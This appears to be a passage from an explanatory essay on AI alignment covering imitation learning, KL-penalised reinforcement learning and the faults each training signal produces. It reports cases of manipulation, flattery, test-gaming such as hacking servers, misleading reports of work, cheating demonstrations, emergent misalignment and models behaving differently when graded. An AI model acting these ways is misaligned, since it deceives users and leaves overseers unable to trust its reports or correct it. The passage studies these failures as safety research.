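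Cohen and Hutter's argument covers only pure imitation. Developers of the leading language models start with imitation and then use reinforcement learning, partly because imitation alone did not make the models as capable as they wanted. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual KL penalty, which discourages the model from departing from the original, is not a reliable safeguard when the original model only predicts what a trusted person would do. In unfamiliar situations, a good predictor gives some probability to actions the person would be unlikely to take, and reinforcement learning can favor those actions without incurring a large penalty.

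For example, suppose the trusted person would take a harmful action once in a trillion times in some unusual situation. The imitator was trained on nothing similar and gives the action a probability of one in a thousand. This error adds only 0.001 nats to the expected log loss in a situation that hardly ever arises, so likelihood training does little to correct it. Now suppose a flawed reward gives the harmful action 1 point and everything else 0, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the harmful action by e^10, or about 22,000, by the reweighting formula from earlier. The action's probability rises to 96 per cent if training starts from the imitator, but to only about 2 in 100 million if it starts from the person's true probability.

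*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes an alternative, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the person would do. There is no known practical way to build one for large models.

In 2026, alignment researchers have been discussing the idea that each kind of training loss tends to produce its own kind of misbehaviour.

| Training signal | Typical fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
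| Prediction of human text | Human vices, such as jealousy and spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Approval from people | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o praised users excessively |
| Automatic checks, such as unit tests | Passing the check by means that defeat its purpose | OpenAI agents hacked into servers at the AI company Hugging Face |
| Approval from another language model | Overselling results and playing down problems | Models gave misleading accounts of work that was hard to check |

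Training against a discriminator fits two of these rows. The generator's target is human behaviour, as in predicting human text, but it learns from the scores of another model, and it can fool that model. Its typical fault should therefore be output that only looks like a person's work, such as a cleverly reworded novel. A second judge, such as VARL's verifier, removes many faults but leaves those that both judges miss.

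Likelihood training doesn't reward a model for fooling a judge, but it does teach the model to reproduce the faults of whoever wrote its examples, and the writer is sometimes another model. For example, o4-mini wrote VARL's puzzle demonstrations and cheated in some of them. If reinforcement learning has taught one model to exploit its tests, a second model can learn to do the same by being trained to predict the first one's output.

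Later training may also affect which of the people in a model's data it resembles. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* discusses the persona selection model, a theory on which a pretrained language model can simulate many authors and characters, and later training steers it towards one of them. The theory could explain "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training on insecure code would steer the model towards a character with one serious vice, and such characters usually have others. If the theory is right, a small set of bad examples could make a model that imitates a trustworthy person imitate someone else instead.

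*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026) describes a conflict between a model's persona and habits that presumably earned rewards in training. In ordinary use, these habits no longer help and don't reflect any consistent personality or goal. A critic replied that growing evidence across models contradicts this account.

OpenAI found that o3 and some newer models reasoned more about how a task is graded or supervised as reinforcement learning went on. This is a problem for any safety argument based on indistinguishability, because a model that recognises when it is being examined could act like a trusted person only during the examination. In Christiano's scheme, Arthur can't know in advance which actions Hugh will review, but that removes the problem only if reviews cover every kind of situation in which Arthur acts.
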